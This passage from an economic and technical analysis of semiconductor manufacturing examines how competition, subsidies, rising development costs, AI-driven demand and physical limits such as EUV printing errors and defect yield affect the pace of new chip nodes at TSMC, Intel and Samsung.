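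Those higher prices also lead the monopolist to innovate more. Some owners upgrade with each improvement, and Intel earns more from every upgrade when AMD isn't there to undercut it. With many more first-time buyers, a monopolist could sell to them without improving its chips much, and it would innovate less than two competitors. Competition also speeds progress when buyers care a great deal about quality and little about price. Both conditions probably fit AI chips in 2026 better than they fitted PC processors in the 1990s, since data centres are adding machines as well as replacing them, so the result for Intel and AMD may not hold for the foundries that make AI chips.

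The distance between competitors also matters. In simulations of two equal companies that cannot learn from each other, one eventually falls seven steps behind, which makes its chips about 3.6 times slower. It then gives up, and the leader slows down. When the companies can learn from each other, but only 40 percent as easily as Goettler and Gordon estimate for Intel and AMD, they innovate 11 percent faster than a monopolist. A rival seems to speed progress most when it can catch up, but only with effort.

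The number of companies never changed in the data, so the 4.2 percent depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how companies and buyers behave. The model also assumes that equipment suppliers advance at a constant pace, whereas Pillai estimates that their pace roughly doubled around 1990. It measures processor performance, which depends on chip design as well as on nodes. Because the difference is so small, the safest reading is that AMD had little effect on the pace of innovation, rather than that monopoly speeds it up.

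### Launching chips more often

As AMD grew stronger in the mid-1990s, Intel launched processors more often and sold each one for less time, and their prices fell faster. *Moore's Law, Competition and Intel's Productivity in the Mid-1990s* (Aizcorbe, 2005) shows why these changes might occur together.

In Aizcorbe's model, each launch has a fixed cost, and a chip's price then falls steadily until the next one replaces it. If prices fall by 30 percent a year, a chip sold for two years averages 71 percent of its launch price, and a chip sold for one year averages 84 percent. If prices fall by 60 percent a year, the averages are 46 and 65 percent. Halving the time on sale therefore raises the average by 13 percent of the launch price in the first case and by almost 20 percent in the second. Faster price declines reduce Intel's revenue but make frequent launches more worthwhile, which is how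 competition can reduce profit and still shorten the interval between launches.

However, Aizcorbe finds that a faster Moore's law would have had the same effect, because Intel's own next chip undercuts the current one much as a better AMD chip does. The model cannot show whether competition from AMD or a faster Moore's law caused the change, and Aizcorbe left the question to later work.

Aizcorbe takes the pace of technology as given and works out how often Intel would launch a chip, while Goettler and Gordon estimate the pace itself. Their findings are compatible, because AMD could have pushed Intel to launch chips more often, with smaller improvements each time, without making performance grow any faster.

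### A new contest at every node

Brian Albrecht, Geoffrey Manne, David Teece and Mario Zúñiga think that counting competitors is the wrong way to measure competition in chipmaking. Their white paper, *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry* (International Center for Law & Economics, November 2025), argues that chipmakers mostly engage in "competition for the market". Each node starts a new contest, and the first company to make it work gets most of the valuable early orders. TSMC, for example, was six to nine months ahead of Samsung at 5 nanometres and won nearly all the big orders for phone chips. They see the winner's high profits as a temporary reward for a risky investment, and the winner must spend much of them on the next contest.

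The lead has changed hands. Intel had 14-nanometre chips before TSMC had 16-nanometre ones, but TSMC overtook Intel at the next node. TSMC fell behind Samsung for a while at 16 nanometres, and Apple split its orders between them. By 2020 Intel had lost the manufacturing lead it had held for decades.

The idea that every node resets the contest is harder to accept. TSMC has stayed at or near the front since N7, and the white paper gives a good reason. From one generation to the next, TSMC can keep 85 to 90 percent of its production tools, along with everything its engineers have learned. The paper credits such successes to "dynamic capabilities", Teece's concept of a company's ability to keep adapting. But if those capabilities last from node to node, so does much of the winner's advantage. The paper also argues against antitrust action in the industry, so its authors have a reason to stress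 how insecure the leader is.

The cadence depends on a weaker condition, that a late company loses a large share of a node's best orders. The 5-nanometre case supports this well. In the interval model, such a loss means a high $h$, and so a shorter interval, for any company with a realistic chance of winning.

### From four companies to three

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and GlobalFoundries, AMD's former manufacturing arm, were the four companies still building the most advanced logic factories in 2017. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre node because it considered the risk too high for the likely return. The cost of developing a node is fixed, so the company that sells the fewest wafers has the highest development cost per wafer.

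The gaps between TSMC's nodes may have grown longer since 2020 because it felt less pressure after GlobalFoundries left the race and Intel fell behind. Harder engineering would explain the longer gaps equally well, and the dates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In July 2025 Intel warned that it might leave the race as well, saying it could cancel 14A, the node after its current 18A, and later nodes if it failed to win a major outside customer. For decades Intel had paid for new nodes by selling its own processors, and the warning implied that these sales were no longer enough. ICLE rightly treats such exits as a normal part of fierce competition, but each one also leaves fewer companies that could take business from the leader if it is late.

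### The field in late 2026

Intel has since changed its mind. Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner*, told investors in July that the company had decided to "fully commit" to high-volume production of 14A in 2028. Risk production for Intel's own chips is due in the second half of 2027. Tan attributed the decision to progress with outside customers and higher demand for Intel's own products.

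The demand for Intel's own products is much easier to see. Outside customers supplied only $293 million, or 5 percent, of the foundry division's $5.8 billion revenue in the second quarter, and Intel's other divisions supplied the rest. Intel had badly misjudged the demand for its products. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how the company cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

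Outside interest is growing from this low base. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) listed eight large chip buyers that were evaluating 14A, though an evaluation does not commit a buyer to an order. In November, Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A. The customer chose a refined version called 18A-P, and Intel has not disclosed the customer's name or the size of the order, according to Rojas's *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (2026). The foundry division still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Hsiao's *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (2026).

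Samsung is still competing but has fallen behind, and it has delayed its 1.4-nanometre node to 2029. It too depends on large customers. In July 2025 it was about to postpone its new Texas factory because it had too few of them. A few weeks later Tesla placed an order that, according to one analyst, was big enough to make the whole factory viable.

Rapidus, a company that Japanese firms set up in 2022 with government backing, is trying to enter the industry with the most advanced chips. It plans to start volume production of 2-nanometre chips in 2027, about two years after TSMC, without having made any earlier generation.

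The two front-runners have similar schedules. Intel started volume production of 18A in the fourth quarter of 2025, the same quarter as TSMC's N2, and both companies plan their next full node for 2028, more than two years later. Buying machines from the same suppliers may explain some of the match, but the similar timing suggests that rivalry now does more to keep the leaders at the same pace than to speed them up.

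### What governments add

Governments support chipmakers mostly to secure a domestic supply of chips, and the effect on the cadence depends on what the money pays for. A subsidy for factories adds capacity but doesn't change the development cost $F$. A subsidy for development should affect the cadence more, since a lower $F$ shortens the best interval.

In November 2024 the US government finalised a $7.86 billion award to Intel, mainly for factories. In 2025 it agreed to take a 10 percent stake in the company, as the Arizona Technology Council (2025) reported. Intel can spend money from selling shares on anything, including its 14A manufacturing process. But it committed to 14A only in the second quarter of 2026, when it could no longer make enough chips to meet demand, so the surge in sales probably explains the decision better than government support does.

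Money is not enough to create a competitor. ICLE cites an estimate that around a dozen Chinese factory projects backed by provincial governments and investors spent $50 billion to $100 billion and collapsed without earning any revenue.

Export controls prevent SMIC, China's largest foundry, from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. It has instead used older machines, exposing the same layer several times to build up a fine pattern. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre-class processor that SMIC had made this way, five years after TSMC started volume production of its own 7-nanometre process, N7. TSMC's first N7 chips hadn't needed EUV either, so SMIC had shown it could follow a known route. Later nodes are much harder to make without EUV because they need more exposures, each of which adds cost and another chance of defects.

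The controls have also helped SMIC by giving it customers. US rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, and HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, moved to SMIC. HiSilicon is therefore a poor example of a customer moving freely between foundries, though the white paper lists it as one. Huawei could no longer buy a better node elsewhere, so SMIC could earn money from an older one without keeping to TSMC's schedule. SMIC also puts little pressure on TSMC, whose other customers can already buy chips several generations ahead of SMIC's.

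So far, state money has mostly kept followers in the race or added new ones, and there is no sign that it has made the next leading node arrive sooner. It may still matter if it keeps the field from shrinking to one company that could safely slow down. A follower can also become the leader, though it may take a long time. Taiwan's government provided about half of TSMC's original capital in 1987, and TSMC took about thirty years to overtake Intel.

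## Rising costs and who pays them

Each new node costs more than the last to develop and equip, yet TSMC spends a smaller share of its revenue on research than it did ten years ago because its sales have grown faster than its research budget, lately because of AI. Rising costs haven't forced TSMC to slow down so far, but its ability to pay for new nodes now depends heavily on AI demand.

### Factories, machines and researchers

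According to Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, the cost of a leading-edge factory doubles about every four years, or rises 19 percent a year. In 2015 Samsung was planning a $14 billion plant, and at that rate its equivalent in 2026 would cost about $94 billion.

Actual fabs cost far less than Rock's law predicts. In July 2026 TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would probably pay for four or more fabs, including packaging plants. That is at most $25 billion each, which means the cost per fab has grown by at most about 5 percent a year since 2015. The comparison is rough because fabs differ in size and in what they make, but the gap is large.

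Fabs vary in size, so the cost of a given amount of capacity is a better guide than the cost of a whole fab. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said that equipment to make 1,000 N2 wafers a month costs substantially more than equipment for the same N3 capacity, and that A14 equipment will cost even more. He attributed the increases to more expensive machines and more complex processes, but gave no figures.

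The most expensive machines are ASML's High-NA EUV scanners, which use wider optics to print finer patterns than ordinary EUV machines can. Each costs close to $400 million, roughly twice as much as an ordinary one. TSMC does not expect to start using them in production until 2030 (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*), two years after A14 is due.

Research has become more expensive too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as

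$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of density}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}.$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity in chipmaking by dividing the growth rate of transistor counts by the number of researchers. It takes the growth rate from Moore's law, since doubling every two years means steady growth of about 35 percent a year. It divides the combined research budgets of chipmakers and equipment suppliers by the wage of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while growth stayed the same, so productivity fell by about 7 percent a year. To keep Moore's law going, the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years.

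The main objection is that these research budgets pay for much more than density, including new product designs, power savings and software. If companies design more kinds of chip, their budgets rise even if density has become no harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower and broader measures of research, and productivity fell sharply each time. However, no company's accounts separate the cost of improving density from other research spending.

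TSMC offers a partial check, because it doesn't design its own chips. N5 raised logic density by 80 percent in two years, or about 29 percent a year on the scale Bloom and colleagues use. A14 should raise it by only 6 to 8 percent a year. Over roughly the same period, from 2019 to 2025, TSMC's research budget grew 2.7-fold. Density growth per dollar of research has therefore fallen by a factor of 10 or more, before allowing for higher wages. But each new node still saves about as much power as earlier ones did, so measuring density alone makes the decline look much worse than it is for customers.

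### Has spending kept pace with sales?

In the interval model, the interval between nodes stays constant only if development cost and profit grow at the same rate. The table uses TSMC's annual accounts for a rough test of this condition. The revenue figures for 2019 to 2023 come from Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited*, and most of the research spending figures come from Stock Alarm's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited*.

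| Year | Revenue (NT$ billion) | R&D (NT$ billion) | R&D share of revenue | Capital spending (NT$ billion) | Capital share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 844 | 66 | 7.8% | 258 | 31% |
| 2016 | 948 | 71 | 7.5% | 328 | 35% |
| 2017 | 977 | 81 | 8.3% | 331 | 34% |
| 2018 | 1,031 | 86 | 8.3% | 316 | 31% |
| 2019 | 1,070 | 91 | 8.5% | 460 | 43% |
| 2020 | 1,339 | 109 | 8.2% | 507 | 38% |
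| 2021 | 1,587 | 125 | 7.9% | 839 | 53% |
| 2022 | 2,264 | 163 | 7.2% | 1,083 | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,162 | 182 | 8.4% | 950 | 44% |
| 2024 | 2,894 | 204 | 7.1% | 956 | 33% |
| 2025 | 3,809 | 246 | 6.5% | 1,272 | 33% |
| 2026 (forecast) | about $176 billion | – | – | $60–64 billion | about 35% |

The 2026 revenue figure assumes growth of about 44 percent in dollars, the forecast that 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026) reported in October.

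TSMC spent about 8 percent of its revenue on research until 2021 and has mostly spent a smaller share since. The share is probably still falling, because all of the company's operating expenses, including administration and sales, came to only 7.8 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Taipei Times (2020) reported that TSMC had expected to keep research at 8.5 percent of revenue until 2030. At that share it would have spent NT$324 billion in 2025, almost a third more than it did.

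TSMC's capital spending varies much more, because the company pays for fabs years before they bring in any revenue. It averaged 35 percent of revenue from 2015 to 2020 and 40 percent from 2021 to 2025. It peaked in 2021 and is now back to about 35 percent.

Profit is a better measure than revenue for the interval model. TSMC spent 18 percent of its gross profit on research in 2019 and 11 percent in 2025. By the square-root rule, that fall alone should have shortened the best interval by about a quarter. Instead, the gap between full nodes grew from two years to nearly three. Much of the extra profit came from demand for AI chips, which raises earnings on old nodes as well as new ones, so the ratio overstates TSMC's reason to hurry. Still, it is hard to argue that TSMC slowed down because it couldn't afford to go faster. Harder engineering and smaller gains from each node explain the longer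 gaps better.

### When denser chips stop getting cheaper

For buyers, the promise of Moore's law was cheaper transistors. The cost of a working transistor is

$$\text{cost per transistor} = \frac{\text{wafer cost per unit area}}{\text{density} \times \text{yield}}.$$

Hutcheson's *Moore's Law 101* reports that Moore told the first national roadmap meeting that the industry's growth wouldn't suffer as long as cost per function fell by at least 30 percent with every doubling of transistors. Hutcheson calculates from this that if density doubles and yield stays the same, the cost per unit of wafer area can rise by up to 40 percent, because twice as many transistors at 0.7 times the cost each come to 1.4 times the original cost.

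A smaller density step leaves much less room for wafer cost to rise. With a step of 1.2, cost per transistor rises as soon as wafer cost goes up by more than 20 percent. Moore's 30 percent drop in cost per transistor was for a full doubling of density, which takes about four steps of 1.2, so the middle column of the table scales the requirement to the size of the step. Requiring the full 30 percent from a single step of 1.2 would be too strict, and would mean wafers had to become 16 percent cheaper (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84).

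| Density step | Allowed rise in wafer cost under Moore's standard | Rise at which transistors stop getting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (textbook) | 40% | 100% |
| 1.3 (N3E over N5) | 14% | 30% |
| 1.2 (A14 over N2) | 9% | 20% |
| 1.15 (N2 over N3) | 7% | 15% |

For decades chipmakers kept cost increases well below the limit. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) cites an estimate that processing a square centimetre of wafer became 5.5 percent more expensive each year between 1983 and 1998. That compounds to 17 percent over a three-year node, less than half the increase Hutcheson's rule allows. Yields also improved, so the cost of each square centimetre of good silicon rose even more slowly.

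Larger wafers did much to hold the cost down, because they let a machine process more silicon at a time. The last increase, to 300 millimetres, came around 2002. Chipmakers expected to move to 450 millimetres at the 22-nanometre node, but Intel introduced that node in 2012 on 300-millimetre wafers, and the industry never made the switch.

Flamm shows how the cadence determines how fast prices fall. If wafer cost per area stays constant, transistors become 21 percent cheaper each year when density doubles every three years, and almost 30 percent cheaper when it doubles every two. By 2018 he found that prices were falling more slowly for memory chips, chips made by foundries and Intel's processors. Some evidence pointed the other way, mostly for Intel, whose own figures showed the area per transistor shrinking by 38 percent a node between 130 and 22 nanometres. That is less than the textbook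 50 percent, but enough to keep cost per transistor falling while wafer costs rose moderately.

By the same arithmetic, A14's smaller density step would nearly end the decline in cost per transistor even if wafer costs rose only 5.5 percent a year, as they did in the 1980s and 1990s. A14 wafers would then cost 13 to 17 percent more than N2 wafers, and transistors would be just 2 to 6 percent cheaper. TSMC says its equipment costs are rising substantially.

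On TSMC's January 2026 call, the UBS analyst Sunny Lin said that cost per transistor had obviously not declined since the 5-nanometre node. Wei didn't dispute this, but answered that customers get more performance for what they pay. Another analyst, Brett Simpson of Arete, said TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20 percent in 2025, for the second year running. That figure overstates the increase for any one node, because customers are also shifting to newer, more expensive wafers.

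Higher costs explain only part of the rise in prices. In 2024 TSMC's gross margin was 56 percent, so customers paid about $2.30 for every dollar of manufacturing cost. By the third quarter of 2026 the margin was 66 percent and they paid about $3. Huang said in January that price increases had only covered inflation in recent years, and credited the higher margins to fuller factories and better productivity. Even if he is right, TSMC kept those savings instead of passing them on to customers.

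### Why buyers still pay

Wei says customers want lower power consumption and higher speed. For data centres, the power saving alone can justify a much higher wafer price.

An AI chip that draws one kilowatt continuously for five years uses about $3,500 worth of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a node that cuts power by 30 percent would save about $1,050 per chip. If a wafer holds 50 working chips, the buyer could pay $50,000 more for the wafer and still save a little money. Lower cooling costs would add to the saving, and discounting future savings would reduce it.

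The saving is worth even more where a site can't get more electricity. If each chip uses 25 to 30 percent less power, the same supply can run 33 to 43 percent more of them. Power doesn't seem to have been the usual limit at the start of 2026, when Wei said cloud companies had told him that their bottleneck was TSMC's silicon, not power. He had a motive to say so, since his company sells the silicon, but he also had good reason to check before building more fabs.

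A phone chip that draws a few watts for a few hours a day uses only a dollar or so of electricity over three years. Phone makers instead pay for new nodes to get longer battery life and faster phones, which customers may not value enough to cover a more expensive chip. Makers of cheap devices have even less reason to pay, so they stay on old nodes. As transistors stop getting cheaper, the buyers who can justify a new node are increasingly those who run their chips hard all day.

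### How much depends on AI

TSMC's accounts already show this shift. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, server and PC processors, and network equipment, made up 58 percent of revenue in 2025 and 68 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The share from smartphones fell from 29 percent to 21 percent. TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

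AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025. In January 2026 the company forecast that its accelerator revenue would grow by 55 to 60 percent a year between 2024 and 2029, and its total revenue by about 25 percent a year. At those rates, accelerators would bring in more than 40 percent of revenue by 2029. In July Wei declined to update the forecast because demand kept rising.

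Capital spending follows the same demand. TSMC decided in July to add $8 billion to its 2026 budget, which Morningstar attributes to the largest cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027. Bits&Chips' *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as 64b* reports an increase in Intel's 2026 spending from $18 billion to $20 billion, with significantly more to follow in 2027.

When asked in January whether the AI demand was real, Wei said, "I'm also very nervous about it." But after months of questioning cloud companies about their finances, he was satisfied that AI was helping their businesses. In July he said he believed each customer's forecast, but warned that "all the truth together is not a truth". When chips are scarce, several companies can each honestly plan to win the same business and together order more chips than the market will need. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030,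 but didn't rule out a dip before then.

### What happened in earlier downturns

In 2023 TSMC's revenue fell by 4.5 percent. The company cut capital spending by 12 percent that year, according to TickerLeague, and barely raised it in 2024. But it raised research spending by 12 percent in both years, and its N2 process entered volume production at the end of 2025, as planned.

The cuts probably reduced TSMC's later capacity instead. A fab takes two to three years to build, so the fabs TSMC didn't start in 2023 weren't available in 2025 and 2026, when it couldn't meet demand. Companies protect development in a downturn because cutting it saves little compared with cutting fabs, and a delayed node would hurt them for years.

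Harsher downturns had only modest effects on the cadence. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001. Intel's next node took three years, but the two after it came quickly enough to keep the average at two years. Sales fell again in 2009, by about a tenth, and Intel's next node was only a month or two behind a two-year schedule.

These slumps were short, and companies could expect customers to return, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if demand fell for good. Looking only at the companies that survived them also makes the record seem better than it was. GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge chip processes in 2018, without any comparable slump, because it couldn't expect a good enough return on the investment.

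### If AI demand fell for good

If a collapse in AI orders permanently halved TSMC's gross profit while the cost of developing a node stayed the same, development would take twice as large a share of profit. If three years was the best interval between nodes at TSMC's 2025 costs and profits, it would therefore lengthen to about 4.7 years under the interval model. The interval would be even longer if the customers who left were those with the most to gain from new nodes, which seems likely.

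But TSMC would lose only about 4 percent of its value in the model by keeping to three years anyway. That is a small price for staying ahead of Intel and Samsung, so the effect on the cadence would depend on whether those two kept going. Both are weaker than TSMC, and Intel still has few outside customers. If Intel gave up, TSMC would have less to fear from slowing down, as well as a financial reason to do it.

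TSMC could also pay for development out of savings. In June 2026 it held $110 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover about 14 years of research at the 2025 rate but less than two years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. TSMC would therefore cut spending on new fabs before research. It has left itself room to do so, since Wei gave no dates for the extra Arizona fabs and said the schedule would depend on the market.

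Projects already under way would delay the effect on new nodes. If AI orders collapsed in 2027, A14 would be about a year from volume production, with most of its development paid for and its first factory building finished. It would almost certainly still arrive in 2028 or soon after, though TSMC might raise output more slowly. The next full node, due around 2031 at a three-year cadence, would still need much of its development and could be delayed. Outsiders might not see a longer interval between nodes until four or five years after the collapse.

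A cut in capital spending would reduce the supply of chips before it delayed a new node. Wei said that capital spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year, a little in 2027 and most of its capacity in 2028 and 2029. By the same timetable, a cut in 2027 would mainly reduce the capacity available in 2029 and 2030. In the meantime, TSMC would keep opening the fabs it had already started, with too few buyers to fill them.

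## Physical limits and yield: what could stop or delay the next generation

No known law of physics rules out the nodes planned for the next decade. Poor yield is more likely to delay them, as it did Intel's 10-nanometre node. Physical limits can still lower yield, because engineers usually get around them by adding manufacturing steps, and every added step can ruin chips.

When engineers say that chips have reached a limit, they may mean that no smaller device could work, that nobody can make one with a useful yield, or that making one would cost more than it is worth. In its industry roadmap, the engineering association IEEE (2020) described printing finer lines by exposing a layer twice with EUV light as "a question of cost, not feasibility". A chipmaker can pay to get past a cost limit and can often raise a poor yield by finding out what goes wrong, but it can only design around a physical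 limit.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Until about 2005, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip packed with them ran no hotter. Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

$$P = C V^2 f,$$

where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is how often it switches. Under Dennard's rule, engineers reduce every length and the voltage by 30 percent. Capacitance and voltage fall to 0.7 of their old values and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, so its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Its area halves too, so each square centimetre gives off as much heat as before.

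The rule works only while the voltage keeps falling. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, an essay by Intel engineers Ghani and Ranade, reports that supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005. Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off, then made further cuts very hard. At room temperature, an ordinary silicon transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage to reduce this current tenfold. At that rate, lowering the transistor's turn-on voltage by 0.3 volts would multiply leakage by 100,000.

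If the voltage stays the same, a 30 percent shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged and doubles the heat per square centimetre. Chipmakers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds and turned to multicore chips. This physical limit ended easy gains in speed but did not stop the cadence, since Intel kept to little more than two years between nodes until 2014.

### Keeping control of a short gate

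Leakage also gets worse as the gate gets shorter. The gate's electric field turns the transistor on and off by controlling the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. In a very short channel, the voltage at the far end also affects the current, so the gate can no longer shut it off fully. Electrons also pass through the layer of insulation under the gate once it is only a few atoms thick.

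At its 45-nanometre node in 2007, Intel replaced the insulation with a material that could be thicker and have the same electrical effect. At 22 nanometres it raised the channel into a fin so that the gate could control it from three sides. The newest nodes use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon sheets. TSMC adopted them at N2, replacing the fins it had used since its 16-nanometre node, as Lammers reported from a 2024 conference. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains that a gate on only three sides risks losing control of short channels.

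The Belgian research centre expects this design to last until the A10 node, around 2030. Its leading candidate to replace it is the complementary transistor, or CFET. Logic circuits use transistors of two opposite types, which now sit side by side, and a CFET stacks one on top of the other. Ghani and Ranade expect stacking to raise density by more than half. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC has built a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, from such a stack.

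The table shows imec's 2026 roadmap, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, and cell height is the height of the standard blocks designers use to build circuits. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of the area a circuit needs.

| Node | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density gain calculated from these sizes |
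|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 nm | 132 nm | – |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.26 |
| A7 | about 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.23 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 1.25 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1.38 |

The nodes arrive every 2.6 years on average, so imec sees no physical reason for the cadence to slow. But density rises only 3.2-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every 7.6 years. The gate pitch hardly changes after 2030, and nearly all the gain comes from shorter cells.

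The figures in imec's roadmap are research targets, and companies may miss them. Intel's 18A, which belongs to the N2 generation, has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and cells at least 160 nanometres high, so its circuits take up about a quarter more area than imec's figures imply. Wccftech describes a version of the roadmap that puts A7 in 2034 and A3 in 2040, and notes that these years are not production dates.

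Stacking saves area without shortening the gate, so it only postpones the leakage problem. Semiconductor Digest explains that even stacked transistors will eventually have channels too short to control. Researchers hope to replace silicon with sheets a few atoms thick, but Ghani and Ranade say that many problems with these materials remain.

### Wires and memory cells

Shrinking a wire raises its resistance. If every dimension falls by 30 percent, the wire is 0.7 times as long but has only about half the cross-sectional area, so its resistance rises by about 40 percent. In very thin copper wires, electrons also collide with the surfaces, which raises the resistance further. Higher resistance slows signals and wastes more power.

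Chipmakers can relieve some of the crowding by moving the power supply to the back of the wafer. Power wires need to be thick, and moving them leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Intel does this in 18A, and TSMC will do it in A16. Imec thinks many chips can do without backside power for now but seems to treat it as essential for stacked transistors. Researchers are also looking for metals to replace copper in the finest wires, work that SemiAnalysis covered in its report on a 2025 conference.

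Memory cells have been harder to shrink. Processors store data on the chip in SRAM, a fast memory that uses six transistors per bit. According to Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028*, an SRAM cell occupies 0.021 square micrometres at TSMC's 2-nanometre node, no smaller than at N5 in 2020. The reported target for A14 is below 0.017. If TSMC only just meets that target, memory density will have risen by less than a quarter in eight years.

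When memory cells don't shrink, the whole chip shrinks less than its logic does. If memory fills half of a chip, doubling the density of the logic shrinks the whole chip by only a quarter. Designers can put some of the memory on a separate die made with an older, cheaper node and stack it with the logic die, as AMD does in some processors. Stacking adds packaging costs, but it avoids paying leading-edge prices for memory cells that are no smaller.

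### Random errors in printing

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the light in older machines. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy, so the same dose of light contains far fewer photons. Photons arrive at random, so the number a spot absorbs typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ around an average of $N$. With 400 photons the variation is 5 percent. If the spot shrinks by 30 percent in each direction and the dose stays the same, it absorbs about 200 and the variation is 7 percent.

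Variation of this kind makes lines rough and occasionally breaks a line or joins two together. Even very rare errors matter because a chip has so many features. If a chip has ten billion contact holes and one in ten billion fails, there is on average one failure per chip, and only 37 percent of chips have none.

Engineers can reduce the variation by using a higher dose of light. In its 2022 roadmap, IEEE projected that the dose would have to triple over four nodes, and its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) reported that this forecast was on track. A higher dose makes each machine print fewer wafers per hour unless the light source gets brighter too. A planned one-kilowatt source would need 1.3 to 1.8 megawatts of electricity for each machine, according to *Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2024).

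The size of the molecules in the light-sensitive coating limits how smooth line edges can be, and more light can't fix that. In one tin-based coating, the molecules sit 1.8 nanometres apart, while IEEE's roadmap allows line edges to vary by only 0.8 nanometres from 2028. Chemists need smaller molecules, but a coating made of them may need even more light.

High-NA EUV machines, with their wider optics, can print features of about 8 nanometres instead of 13. Intel accepted the first commercial one in December 2025, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, and imec says the technology can fully support A10. But wider optics keep a much thinner layer in focus, so the coating must be thinner. A thinner coating absorbs less light, which makes random errors worse. The machines also expose only half the usual area at once, about 4.3 square centimetres, so makers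 of larger chips must join two exposures or split the design. TSMC plans to make A14 without High-NA, so the machines are optional at that node, at least.

Fractilia, a company that sells tools for measuring random errors, calls these errors the largest barrier to the yields that chipmakers expect. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but specialists agree that the problem is serious. *International Conference on EUVL 2025 Conference Report* (Itani, 2025) lists it first among the conference's concerns, as the need to find a coating that is sharp, sensitive and consistent all at once.

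### Heat

Whether a new node makes chips hotter depends on how much it raises transistor density and how much it cuts the power each transistor uses. A14 is planned to fit 1.2 times as many transistors in the same area, with each using 25 to 30 percent less power, so heat per square centimetre would fall by 10 to 16 percent. Stacked transistors might raise density by a factor of 1.5, and with the same power saving, heat per square centimetre would rise by 5 to 13 percent. The lower transistors in a stack are also harder to cool.

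A company can still make a chip that produces too much heat, but customers may be unable to use all of it. Designers already leave parts of some chips switched off at any moment. Better cooling and more efficient power delivery help, but Ghani and Ranade argue that the industry needs a new transistor that runs on less than 0.3 volts. Because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, going from 0.7 volts to 0.3 would save more than 80 percent of that energy. Such a transistor would have to overcome the 60-millivolt limit that ended Dennard scaling. Several experimental designs might do so, but each has difficulties.

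### How defects become costs

Suppose defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of $D$ per square centimetre. A chip of area $A$ then has $AD$ defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

The table applies this formula to a chip of 1 square centimetre, roughly the size of a phone processor, and a chip of 8 square centimetres, about the size of a large AI chip. It assumes a wafer price of $30,000 and ignores the incomplete chips at the wafer's edge.

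| Chip area | Defects per cm² | Yield | Working chips per wafer | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 640 | $47 |
| 1 cm² | 0.5 | 61% | 429 | $70 |
| 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 40 | $756 |
| 8 cm² | 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.6 | $18,500 |

A fivefold increase in defects raises the cost of the small chip by half and the cost of the large one almost 25-fold. Real defects tend to cluster, so large chips do somewhat better than the formula implies, but still much worse than small ones.

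Poor yield delays a node, and it delays large chips most. Suppose a node starts with 0.5 defects per square centimetre and engineers halve that number every nine months. A phone chip's yield is high enough for production at once, but a large AI chip's yield takes 21 months to reach 45 percent. If each halving takes a year, it takes 28 months.

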